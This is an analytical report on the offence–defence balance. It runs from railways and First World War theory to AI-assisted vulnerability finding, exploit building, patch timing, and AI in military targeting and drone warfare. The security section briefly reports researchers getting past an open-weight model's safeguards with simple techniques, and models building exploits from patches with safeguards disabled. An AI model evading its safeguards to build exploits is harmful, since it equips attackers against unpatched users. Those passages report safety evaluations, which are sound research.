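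It was hard to tell whether a railway was meant for attack or defence. France improved its lines to Lorraine so that it could carry its armies to the German frontier, and the same railway system later carried them back to the Marne. A German officer counting tracks and platforms could not know which use the French intended. Russia's broad gauge was closer to a purely defensive measure because, as Jervis pointed out, it made supply harder for any attacker who crossed the border, including Russia.

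Jervis also separated two meanings of "advantage". The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its neighbour spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state with a given army does better to strike first or to wait. High costs of keeping up lead to arms races, while a large reward for striking first makes a crisis more dangerous. Railways complicate the second meaning, because a general could benefit from letting the enemy attack and still need the army ready as early as possible.

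### Van Evera on belief and reality

Van Evera developed the theory further in the 1998 article, listing ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. One is that small changes in strength matter more. Suppose a state is outnumbered two to one, and a surprise move lets it outnumber its enemy two to one. The move makes little difference if an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, but it makes conquest possible if an attacker needs only one and a half times as much.

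Van Evera argues that a mistaken belief that conquest is easy has the same effects as conquest actually being easy, because governments act on what they believe. The "cult of the offensive" before 1914 is the main example. Ferdinand Foch, who later coordinated the Allied armies, claimed to show by arithmetic that better firearms favour the attacker, in a sum that Van Evera reproduces in the 1984 article. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the sum leaves out how much harder it is to hit men in a trench than men crossing a field.

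To test the theory, Van Evera compared periods of European history since 1789. Wars were closely related to leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence, but only loosely to the actual balance. Beliefs were furthest from reality between 1890 and 1918, when leaders thought conquest was easy and it was in fact very hard. Van Evera estimated both the balance and the beliefs from historical accounts, already knowing when the wars had happened, which weakens the test.

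Van Evera attributes Prussia's wars between 1856 and 1871 mainly to diplomacy rather than to railways, because Britain and Russia no longer intervened to protect the balance among the other powers. The war of 1866 fits this explanation, since Prussia could concentrate on Austria because no other great power came to Austria's aid. Van Evera counts railways and better rifles in this period as helping defenders, and larger armies as helping attackers.

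More recent work suggests that making attack harder may not always leave states better off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter an attack with few arms. As attacking becomes easier, their welfare first falls and then rises again, so they are worst off somewhere in the middle.

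### Fearon's objections

Fearon thinks writers on the subject often confuse the offence–defence balance with the balance of power. A technology favours defence only if it makes defending more attractive compared with attacking when both sides use it as well as they can. If one state learns to use it before its rivals, that state becomes stronger. Fearon lists railways in the 1860s among the technologies that people have misread in this way. In 1866, for example, Prussia's extra lines to the border would also have helped it if Austria had attacked first.

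In Fearon's terms, let A be what a state expects to gain from attacking and D what it expects if the enemy attacks. A technology favours defence if it lowers A − D. The autumn of 1914 allows a rough check, because both armies attacked and defended within a few weeks, using much the same equipment. The Germans failed to take Nancy in early September, and the French failed to take the heights above the Aisne a few days later. Both sides did better when defending, so the results were not just due to one side being stronger. It is less clear how much of the defender's advantage came from railways. The French held Nancy while trains were taking troops away from it, so trenches and guns must have been the main reason they held it.

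Fearon also tested whether wars were more common when attack was easier. It seemed hopeless to judge from lists of weapons whether attack or defence had the advantage, so Fearon looked at how wars had turned out. Long wars with few decisive battles suggest that defence was strong, and short, decisive wars suggest that attack was strong.

| Wars between great powers | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
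| Number of wars | 20 | 4 |
| Wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average length | 6.7 years | 0.8 years |

Great powers therefore fought each other more than three times as often in the period when defence was apparently stronger, the opposite of what Jervis and Van Evera would predict. Four wars are a small sample, and the second period ends just before the First World War, the most important one for this report. However, Fearon reports that including it would not change the main pattern.

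Fearon's explanation is that easier attack makes war riskier for everyone. Suppose two states share a region, and each values holding a share x of it at √x, which makes them both risk-averse. If war gives each state an even chance of winning all of the region or none of it, the expected value of war to each is 0.5. A state gets the same value from holding a quarter of the region for certain, so both states prefer any settlement that gives each more than a quarter to fighting.

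Now suppose that war is equally likely to end in victory, defeat or a stalemate that leaves each side with half. The value of fighting rises to 0.57 and each state wants at least 32 per cent, so fewer settlements satisfy both. When a stalemate is likely, war is less risky, and governments have less reason to avoid it.

Fearon attributes much of the quiet of the nineteenth century to the size of armies and to politics. After Napoleon, a mass army could defeat a state and reach its capital within weeks, and rulers who claimed to govern for the people had to justify a lost war to them. Railways added to the danger by moving such armies faster. But Fearon concedes that fast transport can reward whoever strikes first, which would make war more likely. A footnote adds that railways may be an exception, because defenders can destroy track as they retreat and use the rest of the network to bring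 up troops.

Van Evera considers the argument logically sound but replies that very few leaders have treated strong offence as a reason for caution. That is a fair challenge to Fearon's explanation, but it does not answer another of his points, that Europe's great powers did not fight each other for 24 years after 1890, when belief in attack was supposedly at its height.

### Do machines matter less than the people who use them?

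Lieber doubts both that inventions fall neatly into offensive and defensive kinds and that beliefs about them do much to start wars. In *War and the Engineers*, Lieber (2008) examines railways, then small arms and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons. In the earlier article on the same four technologies, Lieber grants that an invention can occasionally favour one side, but concludes that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war".

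Damon Coletta, who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that Lieber found that in case after case greater mobility served defensive aims as well as offensive ones. The Union's transfer of troops to Chattanooga in 1863 fits this well because it helped an invading army defend itself. Lieber also assumes that powerful armies soon learn to make the best use of new equipment. Coletta objects that some learn much sooner than others, and the history of railways supports him. France had good lines in 1870 but could not run them properly in wartime, which it had learned to do by 1914.

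Biddle (2001) argues in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* that the ease of attack depends mainly on the strategy and tactics commanders choose, and finds that a theory built on these predicts results better than one built on technology. According to a 2005 review, Biddle's 2004 book *Military Power* makes the more modest claim that the way armies fight matters as much as their size and equipment.

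The German offensive of March 1918 supports the modest version. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, credits its early success mainly to infiltration tactics, in which small groups of infantry slipped past strongpoints and left them for others to deal with. No new machine explains why it went better than earlier attacks, although the Germans also had superior numbers where they struck. Paier attributes the eventual failure to broken ground and the lack of a clear goal after the breakthrough. Better tactics got the Germans through the trenches but did not move guns and shells across the old battlefield any faster or stop Allied reserves from arriving.

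Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones could help Taiwan against a Chinese attack by raising the attacker's losses and disrupting its supplies, but that this depends on affordable purchases, secure production and changes in how Taiwan's forces fight. Similarly, to move twenty divisions by rail in 1914, France needed joint commissions of officers and managers as well as track, and a commander willing to strip troops from his eastern front.

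### Why governments feared being late

A railway could strengthen the defence in battle and still make governments hurry towards war, because the two effects come at different times. Before the fighting, both sides use trains to bring their armies to the frontier, and each worries that the other will finish first. Once the fighting begins, the attacker advances on foot away from its railways, while the defender retreats towards its own.

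There is good evidence that railways helped defenders in battle. Trains from Lorraine helped the Allies outnumber the German right wing on the Marne, and in March 1918 reserves reached the broken British front on the second day. Exhaustion and bad roads, among other things, also weakened the attackers in both campaigns, so railways only partly explain the defenders' success.

What leaders said and did in July 1914 is evidence that they feared delay. Joffre told the French cabinet on 29 July that, once Germany had begun its own preparations, each day's delay in calling up reservists would lose France "ten to twelve miles" of territory. The next day Moltke urged Austria to mobilise, warning that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Van Evera adds that governments made some of their preparations in secret, which suggests that they thought even a short head start was worth having.

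Joffre's figure of 16 to 19 km is about a day's march, which agrees with the formula above, in which the attacker gains one day's advance for each extra day before the defender's reserves set out. He was probably right about how much ground each day of delay would lose. But France lost far more territory than a day or two of delay would have given up, and it still stopped the invasion. A late start was therefore less dangerous than it had seemed after the wars of 1866 and 1870, at least for a large country with working railways behind its front.

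However, lost ground was hard to win back. Jervis noted that an attacker who can dig in quickly may keep what it took at the start, and the Germans did this after the Marne, holding much of northern France until 1918. Strong defence can therefore increase the reward for moving first. Van Evera argues instead that moving first gains little when defence is strong. That is true of attempts to conquer a whole country, but less true of attempts to seize a border province or a mining district.

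Railways also gave Germany a reason to start early, because its right wing needed the junction at the fortress of Liège to bring up supplies. Van Evera thinks the Germans attacked the fortress at once so that Belgium would not have time to prepare its defence, and that this was one reason mobilisation meant war for Germany, while other states could mobilise and wait.

It is much harder to show that the fear of being late caused the war. Van Evera admits that direct evidence of the leaders' motives is scarce. The leaders' warnings show that they hurried once the crisis had begun, but not that they would have kept the peace if trains had been slower. Germany also wanted a larger sphere of influence, and its neighbours were determined to resist. Many generals privately expected a long war and planned to attack anyway. Lieber may therefore be right that beliefs about technology did not decide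 whether there was a war, although they seem to have left diplomats less time to prevent one.

Jervis thought that if the powers had known how strong defence was, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. Better knowledge would have removed much of the temptation to attack, but probably not all of the pressure to mobilise quickly. Even a purely defensive army needed its reservists in place before an invader arrived, and the other side could not tell the trains taking them to the frontier from trains carrying troops for an attack.

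## AI and software security: who gains from finding flaws faster

Software security offers the best evidence so far on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Both sides use AI models to look for flaws in programs, and in 2026 companies and research groups published figures on how fast each side works.

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, for example to read private files. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Attackers and defenders both have to find the flaw first. Attackers then have to build an exploit and get it to the machines they want to break into, while defenders have to write a patch and install it wherever the program runs. A few programmers may write the patch, but thousands of companies may then have to install it.

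AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster. Who gains depends largely on what happens after a flaw is found, much as the campaign of 1914 depended on what happened beyond the railhead.

### Searching one's own code first

Defenders start with an advantage that resembles interior lines. A program's developers can find and fix flaws before they release it, when no attacker has a copy. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that Google's AI found a bug that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for it to be patched before release.

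Project Glasswing was an attempt to extend this head start to other defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but shared it with organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could secure their software first (Anthropic, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before.

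It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separated finding flaws from exploiting them. On some fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. Its advantage in finding flaws was harder to measure. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

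The biggest clear improvement was therefore in the attacker's second stage. This improvement also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms. But a defender who has confirmed a flaw still has to repair it, while an attacker with a working exploit can go straight to choosing targets.

### When more searching helps the defender

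In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued, in Murphy and Stone's summary, that more investment helps attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest a lot. When defenders search little, they have probably missed any flaw that an attacker finds. But a program that does not change has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who search hard enough could find them all.

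A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side, searching separately, has a probability *p* of finding any one of them. The defender removes a share *f* of the flaws it finds, by repairing them and installing the patches. The attacker can then expect to have

100 × p × (1 − f × p)

usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender removes all it finds | If it removes 90% | If it removes half |
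|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

The second column shows the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe described. As both sides search harder, the attacker has more flaws to use until each side finds half of them, and fewer after that. The figures in the last column never fall. If defenders remove half or fewer of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

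This calculation simplifies real software. New code brings new flaws, some flaws matter far more than others, and an attack may need several. Two sides using similar models would also tend to find the same flaws, which helps a defender who fixes them promptly. But the calculation still shows why better searching is of limited use to defenders who cannot keep up with repairs.

### Repairs that fall behind

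Open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, often depends on volunteers for repairs. Anthropic reported in its May update that Mythos Preview had searched more than a thousand open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them as serious. Security firms and Anthropic's own staff had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587 as real, although they rated some as less severe than the model had.

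By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had yet to be reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public dashboard, which listed 1,596 reports and 97 known patches for flaws of all kinds.

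May was too early to judge, since developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The security company VulnCheck counted again in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 9 November Anthropic's list had grown to 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. Since September the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

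The count probably makes repairs look slower than they were. Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, and they cannot repair flaws that nobody has told them about. About 1,654 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. But the 217 fixes are still only 3 per cent of the public findings. In the calculation above, defenders needed to remove more than half of the flaws they found before extra searching could help them.

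The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, far more than VulnCheck counted. The larger total probably includes flaws that partners found in their own software, which VulnCheck's count would leave out.

Companies that repair their own code have done far better than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used a weaker Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Known fixes to open-source projects rose by 120 between late May and early November, less than one a day. The figures cover different kinds of flaws, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A company can find a flaw and assign its own programmer to it the same afternoon. An outside researcher has to write to a volunteer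 who may have hundreds of other reports to read, many of them wrong. VulnCheck notes that curl's maintainers refused to accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

The Prussian railways had a similar problem in 1866, when contractors sent supplies forward faster than anyone could unload them. The remedy for software is similar too. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

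### The race to install a patch

A patch protects a company only after the company installs it. Companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 days in 2024, according to figures from Verizon in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), patching is slow partly because staff often have to test a patch to make sure it will not crash their systems, and because many patches require them to shut machines down for a while.

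Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. They can use the patch at once, whereas an invader in 1914 had to repair the defender's railway before using it. Sherman's crews had to relay the track to Atlanta mile by mile, but a copied exploit may work on any machine, in any country, that still runs the old version.

Until recently, defenders were safer because experts took so long to build an exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. They tested how quickly Anthropic's models could build exploits with their safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. It also succeeded with 8 of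 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. On a fairly fast corporate schedule, a Windows patch takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of enrolled machines.

These tests left out part of an attacker's work. The Firefox exploits ran against one browser component in isolation, but a real attacker must also choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. Some attackers are already quick, however. One security firm told Axios that it watched an attacker build an exploit within nine hours of a flaw becoming public and then aim it at government customers.

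If an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit after a patch appears, and a company needs *I* days to install the patch, the company is exposed for I − E days:

| Case | Days to build the exploit (E) | Days to install the patch (I) | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, median company | 30 | 43 | 13 |
| AI in twelve hours, median company | 0.5 | 43 | 42.5 |
| AI in one hour, median company | 0.04 | 43 | 43 |
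| Human expert, patch installed in a week | 30 | 7 | 0 |
| AI in twelve hours, patch installed in a week | 0.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

Cutting the time attackers take to build an exploit after a patch is released from a month to twelve hours more than triples the median company's exposure time. Cutting it further, to one hour, adds less than half a day. Attackers have therefore already gained most of what they can from building these exploits faster, and nearly all of the exposure now comes from the time defenders take to install the patch. The defender has the slow last stage here, whereas in the railway pattern the attacker had it, because he had to cover it on foot.

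Software makers can get fixes to users sooner. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Makers can also reveal less about the flaws they fix. Mozilla writes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect users who are slow to update. This secrecy is less useful than it was, because a model can now use the changed code to find the flaw.

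### Is six or seven months long enough?

Anthropic's restriction could protect defenders only until attackers had a comparable model. That model was most likely to be open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the numbers that make it work so that anyone can download, run and change it. The developer cannot recall such a model or stop users from removing its safeguards.

Three estimates suggest that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models in cyber skills by about four to seven months. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best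 closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had published in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about equal to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had launched in June, which implies a delay of roughly five months. Moonshot had cut hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but this evidently did not leave the model far behind.

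Six months is enough time to deal with a single flaw if someone starts at once. If a developer finds a flaw on the day a new closed model becomes available, takes the full 90 days before making it public, and the median company then takes 43 days to install the patch, the total is 133 days, or about four and a half months. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took only two weeks to patch on average, which would cut the total to 57 days. The slower schedule fits into six months but not into four, the low end of AISI's range.

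The delay looks much too short for defenders to fix the whole backlog. Seven months after Glasswing began, most of Anthropic's findings were still not public. Even after the median time to install a patch has passed, half of companies have yet to install it. Each new closed model also starts a new delay and brings more flaws to find before defenders have fixed the earlier ones.

A head start also doesn't help with patches that appear after it has ended. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using GLM-5.3 against Firefox. They gave the model only what an attacker could have known at the time. It built working attacks on all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48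 hours to build. The attacker could then read files on a victim's computer if the victim simply visited a web page.

The low price excludes more than $100,000 that the team spent on preparation and early tests. A similar effort against Chrome failed, although stronger models might do better. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and this probably made later attacks harder.

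According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to strengthen the safeguards. The median company takes about three times as long to install one critical patch. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with that of Ament and colleagues, who met no refusals.

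Z.ai justified publishing the model by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, the journalists Baptista and Chen report. The argument has some force, because Glasswing left most of them out. It applies best to those who can fix their own code. A hospital that runs other people's software still has to wait for the patch and then find a time to install it.

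### Which defenders can keep up

Leading technology companies face quite different risks from everyone else. Murphy and Stone call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", firms that rely on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

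Many firms got away with weak security because there were more weak targets than skilled attackers. Breaking in took expert time, so criminals chose the most lucrative targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make each attack cheaper and bring many more firms within reach. They also find that companies tend to raise security spending only after a successful attack, which means much of the defence would arrive late.

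Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI often favours offence. The evidence on patching supports this claim most strongly for equipment that its owners can rarely switch off. Xiao and colleagues give the examples of industrial control systems and medical devices, many of which have fixed maintenance dates or software that only the manufacturer can change. If a factory installs patches every six months, a flaw announced just after one round stays unpatched for six months, which is as long as the open-weight delay.

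The same argument fits less well where attackers still have a slow stage of their own. Once inside a network, they usually have to move from machine to machine to reach anything valuable. One of AISI's simulated company networks takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each step gives an alert defender a chance to notice the attack. AISI's earlier simulations had no active defenders, so they probably made the attacker's job too easy. The newer ones have stronger security, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor the Anthropic model completed the hardest of them.

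Defenders can also create the equivalent of ground to fall back on. Even when the latest patch hasn't arrived, two-factor authentication limits what a thief can do with a stolen password, and detailed logs give warning of a break-in. GLM-5.3 needed a second flaw in Firefox, which shows the value of such layers, but also that a capable model can sometimes get through more than one. Reserves are scarcer, because someone has to check the patches that an AI model can draft quickly, and many open-source projects have only a few people to do it.

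Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, and considered how AI might change each one. Defenders can shape and monitor their own networks, and attackers have to get past every layer. But attackers choose the target and the moment and need to succeed only once, while defenders have to keep their systems running and deal with more bureaucracy. Lohn concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. The results from 2026 support this, but they make it easier to tell who is likely to gain. A company that writes its own software and can install a patch the same day should gain, while one that runs old software from many suppliers probably will not, at least for the next few years.

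Some defences do not depend on finding flaws before attackers do. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. That takes years, but like the flooding of the Yser, it would protect defenders without patches or reinforcements having to arrive in time.

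## AI in military planning, supply and targeting

An exploit can reach a computer in another country within seconds, but an army still has to drive, sail or fly to its enemy. AI can shorten the work done before an army moves, such as drawing up plans, estimating what units will need and choosing targets. It can also help steer drones, but it cannot widen a road or make a lorry faster. Its effect on a campaign therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from staff work rather than transport.

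### Planning and supply

The clearest measurements of faster planning come from exercises. In September 2025 the US Air Force held a two-week trial in Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British officers worked on simulated operations. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. It found that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made.

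The comparison makes the software look better than it was. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) notes that the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data beforehand. The organisers also had to add the effects of bad weather by hand. In another Air Force test, an algorithm produced ten plans in about eight seconds while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the algorithm's plans were workable (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

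Eighteen minutes can matter a great deal to aircraft already in the air. On the ground, even an attacker moving 100 km a day, as the Russian columns did on the way to Kyiv, covers little more than a kilometre in that time. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* makes the larger claim that AI compresses staff decisions from days to minutes. Saving days could have mattered to the French in 1940, who had only a day or two to spare. But Georges had misjudged where the Germans were heading, so a faster staff might only have sent his reserves the wrong way sooner.

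Supply may be a more promising use of AI, because armies have often had enough food and ammunition but in the wrong place, as the Germans did in France in 1870. Walton College's *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* describes US Army models that forecast what units will need from live data on fuel, ammunition and spare parts. US Marines in the Pacific are testing a "logistics decision engine", according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). Their planners currently search several databases and build a spreadsheet from the results.

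An army with better forecasts still depends on ports, fuel and vehicles. The Marine Corps Association's *The Role of Logistics in Deterrence* examines 52 crisis deployments, which took an average of 15 days where troops, facilities and stocks were already in the region and 49 days where they were not. If AI saved three days of planning, it would shorten the first kind of deployment by a fifth and the second by only 6 per cent. This difference favours a defender fighting close to its own depots and railways, though an attacker who has built up stocks near the border gets the same benefit.

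Attackers want these tools too. The Chinese military is adopting AI to forecast demand, choose routes and allocate supplies, and its planners have long seen logistics as decisive in any campaign against Taiwan. The Strategist's *China's military AI logistics* (2026) predicts gains in peacetime but vulnerabilities in war. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* proposes that AI could reroute shipments and schedule beach landings if ports became unusable. Neither plan has been tested in war, and ships would still have to cross the water under fire.

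### Maven and the air attack on Iran

Faster targeting has already been tested on a large scale in war. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct strikes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the American command for the region used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

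AI probably accounts for only part of the opening day's pace, since an attacker who picks the date can prepare target lists and aircraft in advance. By the end of the first month the total had reached 13,000, or a little over 400 a day after the opening day, less than half the initial pace. The software had presumably not become slower, so the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets probably set the limit.

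Aircraft return to base for fuel and bombs after each strike, so an air force does not outrun its supplies the way an army can outrun its railhead. Faster preparation therefore helped the attacker directly, because no slow march followed to use up the time saved.

However, the strikes did not bring victory. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) also counts the war as a failure of strategic air power, one of several, despite the help of AI. Generals before 1914 made a similar mistake when they judged a war plan mainly by its opening weeks.

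An invader could use the same kind of system to delay a defender's reserves by striking the bridges and stations they need. AI could help an attacker do this damage within hours of the war starting, although the air attack on Iran did not test that.

Defenders can use targeting software to watch for an attack. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its own version of Maven was fully operational. NATO headquarters had used the system in exercises to follow events and speed up decisions. If such software detected troops gathering near a border, a defender might gain the days it needed to load its reserves. But the defender would still have to act on the warning, as the Russians at Gorlice failed to do.

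### Drones and supply lines in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drones have made movement near the front dangerous for both armies. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, describes a "kill zone" within 15 to 20 km of the front line, where drones threaten anyone who moves. It considers the two sides' supplies of drones and other unmanned systems roughly equal, so one army's superiority does not by itself explain the danger.

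Such a zone should help whoever has to move less, which is usually the defender. In March 2025 Ukraine launched the "Drone Line" project, which The Insider describes as an attempt to stop Russian assaults before they reached the Ukrainian infantry. The Russians still advanced, mainly by infiltrating in small groups. In Open Forum's *Ukraine's drones take the fight to Russia*, George Barros of ISW argues that Ukraine should widen the zone to at least 45 to 50 km to prevent this infiltration.

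A defender's reserves have to cross the same zone. Mid-range drones, which now operate between about 30 and 200 km from the front, can reach the roads and railways behind it. At Verdun, they could have reached both the French railhead and the road from it.

The best record of what drones do to an army's supplies comes from Russian-occupied southern Ukraine. The R-280 road runs 700 km from Rostov-on-Don in Russia to Crimea. ACLED's *Ukraine's drone campaign is dismantling Russia's military supply network* (2026) counts 361 Ukrainian attacks around the road and the nearby crossings into Crimea from January to June 2026. Nine in ten were drone strikes.

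| Period in 2026 | Main change in targets | Pace of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | Radars, air defences and depots | 20–25 a month |
| March–April | More lorries, fuel tankers and convoys | 46 in March, 80 in April |
| Mid-May | Russia closes the road to military traffic and escorts convoys | A sharp drop |
| June | Bridges, railways and energy sites as well as vehicles | 42 a week at the start of the month |

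This averages about two attacks a day over the six months. Even if ACLED missed some and many of the attacks involved several drones, they could hardly have destroyed more than a small share of the traffic on such a long road. They probably did more harm by closing routes and forcing the Russians onto a few crossings, which Ukraine then attacked. Drones hit the road and rail bridge at Henichesk on 10, 17 and 20 June.

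Ukrainian drones can return while repair crews are still at work, whereas the Confederate raiders who cut Sherman's railway in 1864 could not keep coming back. The drones hit replacement pontoon bridges within days of their being built. Russia has brought back armoured trains to carry supplies and protect its railway repair troops, but drones have destroyed some of the locomotives, according to RUSI's *Ukraine's Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia's Rear Defences*.

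Ukraine can afford to repeat these attacks because the drones cost less than $50,000 each. A Storm Shadow cruise missile, which Ukraine used against the Chonhar crossing in 2023, costs about $2 million, enough to buy forty drones. ACLED also cites reports that 5,000 to 8,000 people in Ukraine's drone units are attacking the supplies of 250,000 to 300,000 Russian soldiers.

The same strikes can serve defence or attack. NV's *Ukraine's drone swarms systematically dismantle Russian frontline logistics* (2026) reports that in March ISW thought Ukraine was probably trying to hinder Russia's 2026 offensive. By June, Kirichenko's *Ukrainian drones are cutting Russian logistics and reshaping the battlefield* (2026) was describing the strikes as preparation for Ukrainian offensives too. Russian troops in the south need the R-280 highway whether they are advancing or holding what they took in 2022.

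Russia has attacked Ukrainian transport in the same way. In January 2026 it stepped up a campaign against supply lines up to 100 to 120 km behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A Ukrainian brigade moving to a threatened sector therefore faces a danger that Joffre's corps did not, because in 1914 the lateral railways were far beyond the range of German guns.

### How much of the effect comes from AI?

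The Russian campaign provides a rough test of how much these drones depend on AI. Russia had fitted them with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, so that pilots could steer them from farther away. On 1 February SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine, and ISW soon judged that Russia's ability to hit distant supply lines was declining. Losing the link would have mattered much less to a drone that could find its own target, so the extra range must have come largely from the connection to a human pilot.

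Ukrainian improvements also depended on radio. NV quotes a Russian military blogger who reported that Ukrainian drones had moved to new frequencies to get past Russian jamming. ACLED attributes the success in the south to low costs, repeated strikes and earlier attacks on Russian air defences, and does not credit AI. AI may still have helped to analyse images or pick routes, since a count of attacks would not show this. But on present evidence, cheap drones and good communications explain most of the restriction on movement.

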